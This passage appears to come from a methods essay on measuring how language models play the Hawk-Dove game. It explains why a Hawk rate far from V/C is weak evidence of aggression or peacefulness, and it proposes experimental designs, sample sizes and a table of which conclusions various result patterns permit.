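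The dictator game could help explain a low Hawk rate. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so the first player has no fight to fear and no opponent's choice to predict. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models with people in this game and in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the offer. Four models were consistently more generous than people. Only five of the ten offered more when the other player could reject, so the rest were apparently not being generous to avoid rejection. If a model gives money away in the dictator game, its low Hawk rate is weaker evidence that it failed to play the equilibrium.

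The instructions also matter. Kundu and colleagues told their models to maximize their own points. Foster's prompts listed the earnings but gave no goal, which left a model more room to take the other player's earnings into account.

A model may also be playing one side of a pure equilibrium, in which one player always chooses Hawk and the other always chooses Dove. Its Hawk rate will then be 100 percent or zero, depending on its role. Both rates are far from 40 percent, but together they form an equilibrium in which neither player gets hurt. To detect this, a researcher has to look at both players' choices in the same match.

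In repeated play, the benchmark changes. Two players who take turns playing Hawk never fight each other, even though each has a Hawk rate of 50 percent, slightly above the ESS rate of 40 percent. Two independent players at the ESS fight in 16 percent of rounds. Animals that meet repeatedly may settle into ranks instead of taking turns. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) shows that a few biologically realistic changes to the original game can explain why dominance hierarchies are so common. In a stable hierarchy, an individual's Hawk rate depends mostly on whom it meets.

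Finally, the model may select the right mix and fail to carry it out. If it always plays the more likely action, its Hawk rate is zero at V/C = 0.4 and 100 percent at V/C = 0.6. A researcher who tested only one of these ratios would mistake this failure to randomize for unusual peacefulness at 0.4 or extreme aggression at 0.6.

### Why the ESS is not a standard of rationality

The ESS describes which behaviour can last in a population where successful strategies spread. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) explains that players in such a theory must have strategies but need not be consciously rational. Selection moves the population's Hawk rate towards V/C without anyone calculating it.

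A language model with fixed weights does not go through this evolutionary process while it plays, but training could supply a similar one. According to *Modelling cultural evolution*, when many agents learn by reinforcement, their combined behaviour approximately follows the replicator equation, with reward in place of reproductive success. If developers trained many agents on Hawk-Dove against one another, V/C would be a reasonable prediction for the group's Hawk rate, but not for each agent's, since the group could consist of some agents that always play Hawk and others that always play Dove. The evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect V/C from a model that was trained on other things and then given the game in a prompt.

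Whether a player's Hawk rate is rational depends on how its opponents play. Suppose that opponents fight 10 percent of the time, which is plausible given how often recent models yield in published tests. In the running example, always fighting then averages 1.65 per game, always yielding averages 0.9, and following the ESS averages 1.2, which is 0.45 less than always fighting. A model that fought every time would be making the best possible reply, even though its Hawk rate would be 60 percentage points above V/C.

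Sun and Guo turn this point into a general test. They call an equilibrium state-robust if each player's strategy remains a best reply when the estimate of what others do is slightly wrong. Hawk-Dove in a single population has no state-robust equilibrium, because any error in the estimate makes either fighting or yielding strictly better than the mix. They also describe how to check a recommendation against a range of possible opponents. In the running example, if we know only that opponents fight between 30 and 50 percent of the time, no strategy is a best reply throughout the range. If we know that they fight less than 20 percent of the time, always fighting is a best reply throughout the range.

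A player can rationally choose Hawk with probability V/C if it knows only that its opponent is interchangeable with it and is reasoning about the same problem. This argument relies on the symmetry of the players, not on evolution, and it requires each player to expect the other to choose Hawk with probability exactly V/C.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can turn a departure from an evolutionary prediction into a claim about a model's character. The researchers had language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. Their evolutionary model predicted that defection would take over as the stakes rose, but the language models cooperated more. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign of alignment training and of human-like reasoning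 learned from the training data.

That may be right, but the gap is weak evidence for it. In evolutionary models of finite populations, higher stakes usually matter because they strengthen selection, and the language models were not under selection. Multiplying every penalty by ten also leaves each player's best replies unchanged, so standard game theory doesn't predict more defection. To attribute the change to alignment training, researchers would have to compare the same models before and after it.

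V/C is still useful as a reference point for incentives. If agents meet at random, choose independently and fight more often than V/C, yielding has a higher expected payoff than fighting, so any one of them would gain by yielding more. If they fight less often than V/C, fighting has the higher expected payoff. This holds whatever the agents' reasons are, but not when copies of a model tend to choose alike.

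### A workable comparison

A better experiment would use several V/C ratios, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and leave out 0.5, because position habits and a high temperature both push pooled Hawk rates towards 50 percent. The Hawk rate of a model that mixes should rise steadily with V/C, while the rate of one that follows a threshold will jump from 0 to 100 percent. Adding a game with unequal values and one in which two Doves get nothing would help identify models that respond only to their own payoffs or recite the formula.

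The researcher should also multiply V and C by the same factor, since this leaves V/C unchanged. Foster varied the base prize this way. A tenfold increase never moved a model's average share by more than 4.4 points, but some individual results moved much more. Gemma 4, playing Column at k = 8 and answering immediately, chose Left 20.8 percent of the time with a $10 base, 39.8 percent with $100 and 24.8 percent with $1,000. A researcher who used only the $100 version would have got an unrepresentative rate.

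Foster's 12 versions, which balance neutral letters and listing order, are a good template for labeling the actions. A separate condition could use the words "Hawk" and "Dove" to measure how much the names change the rate. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' Prisoner's Dilemma, the action words mattered more than the game's name or the scale of the payoffs.

Near a Hawk rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 points either way with 30 replies, 9 points with 120 and 4.5 points with 480. A Hawk rate of 40 percent from 30 replies is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 58 percent. It takes about 200 replies to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 40 percent from 50 percent. Rates near 0 or 100 percent can be estimated with fewer replies. If a model never plays Hawk in 30 replies, its true rate is probably below 10 percent, and after 480 replies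 without a Hawk it is probably below 1 percent.

These margins assume that every reply has the same chance of being Hawk. In the example with six all-Hawk and six all-Dove prompts, the 480 replies provide only 12 independent observations of how the model would respond to a new version, so the actual margin is about 28 points. Foster allows for this in the main statistical tests by treating each version as a cluster. Rounds of a repeated game need similar caution. The nine most capable models in Affonso's study played only one match against each program, so their Chicken rates depend on a few matches, however many rounds each match had.

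Forty replies to each of 12 versions at each of four ratios come to 1,920 decisions per condition. This is practical, since Foster collected 8,640 game decisions per condition from each open-weight model. The results should include the Hawk rate for each prompt, the test for a common rate, and the pooled share at each ratio.

The researcher should ask, in separate conversations, what probabilities the model would choose and how often it expects the opponent to fight. Separate conversations are safer because a model that has just written "40 percent Hawk" may choose its action differently from one that has not. Sinishaw and colleagues asked for a probability distribution and an intended action in the same reply, but scored only the distributions. Comparing the distributions with the actions would show whether models follow the mix they state.

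Studies should report both the mix a model states and the actions it chooses, because either alone can mislead. In Kundu and colleagues' version of Chicken, the equilibrium Hawk rate is 10 percent. If a model stated that probability but never went straight when asked for a single action, it would seem to be playing the equilibrium based on its stated mix alone, even though its actions would look too cautious.

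Testing whether an agent can mix over time requires sequences in which it sees its earlier choices. At a Hawk rate of 40 percent, independent choices should switch between Hawk and Dove 48 percent of the time, and the chance of Hawk should be the same after a Hawk as after a Dove. The number of Hawks should also vary between sequences. In Foster's ten-decision sequences with equal probabilities, the commercial models' shares varied only a fifth to a third as much as independent choices would. Nemotron erred in the other direction, choosing the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of its 48 sequences. A fair coin would do so in about three.

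**Joint outcomes.** Researchers should report how often both players fight, only one does, and neither does. Foster calculated a related figure, the chance that two runs of the same prompt give the same answer. When Gemma 4 with reasoning played as Row at k = 2, two runs agreed 100 percent of the time, although its pooled share was one half. With the random-number tool, they agreed 50 percent of the time, as independent coin tosses would. In Hawk-Dove at the ESS of the running example, two independent players should agree 52 percent of the time. Researchers also need to run actual matches, because names such as "Player 1" can lead copies into different roles.

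The experiment needs at least three conditions: no tool, an optional random-number tool, and a tool with an instruction to fight whenever the number is below V/C. If a model plays Hawk at the right rate only with the instruction, it can follow a mixed strategy but did not choose one itself. If the optional tool is enough, the model could choose the mix but needed the tool to carry it out. Foster cautions that offering a tool also adds text to the prompt and gives the model an extra turn, so the random number may not explain the whole change. A fourth condition with an irrelevant tool, such as a calendar, would help measure the effect of the extra text and turn.

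### Which conclusions the results permit

A model is most clearly aggressive when it fights even though, by its own forecast of the opponent's move, yielding would earn it more. Frequent fighting alone should not be enough to call a model aggressive. The table shows what a researcher could conclude about aggression from different patterns of results.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
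| --- | --- |
| A pooled Hawk rate at one V/C, with no rates for separate prompts | None, whether or not the rate matches V/C |
| The rate depends mainly on letters or listing order | The model responds to the presentation; no conclusion about aggression |
| The same rate on every prompt and at every V/C | The model has a fixed tendency to fight that often; a match at one ratio is a coincidence |
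| Always Dove below V/C = 0.5 and always Hawk above it, with correct stated mixes | The model fails at implementation; it is neither peaceful nor aggressive |
| The same jump, with a forecast that the opponent fights half the time | The model plays a best reply to a guess; it is neither peaceful nor aggressive |
| Below V/C without a tool and close to it with an optional one | The low rate was not restraint |
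| Close to V/C on each prompt and at every ratio, with independent choices | The model is as aggressive as the ESS in these games |
| Below V/C on each prompt and at every ratio, in stated mixes as well as choices, with or without a tool | The model is less willing to fight than the ESS; generosity, fear of injury and expected similarity all remain possible reasons |
| Each player fights in half the rounds of a repeated game, but almost never both at once | The players take turns, with fewer costly fights than at the ESS |
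| Always Hawk, with a forecast that the opponent will yield | The model takes what it expects to get without a fight; its willingness to risk one is unknown |
| Nearly always Hawk under all labels, even when it forecasts that the opponent fights more often than V/C | The model is aggressive at the stated payoffs |
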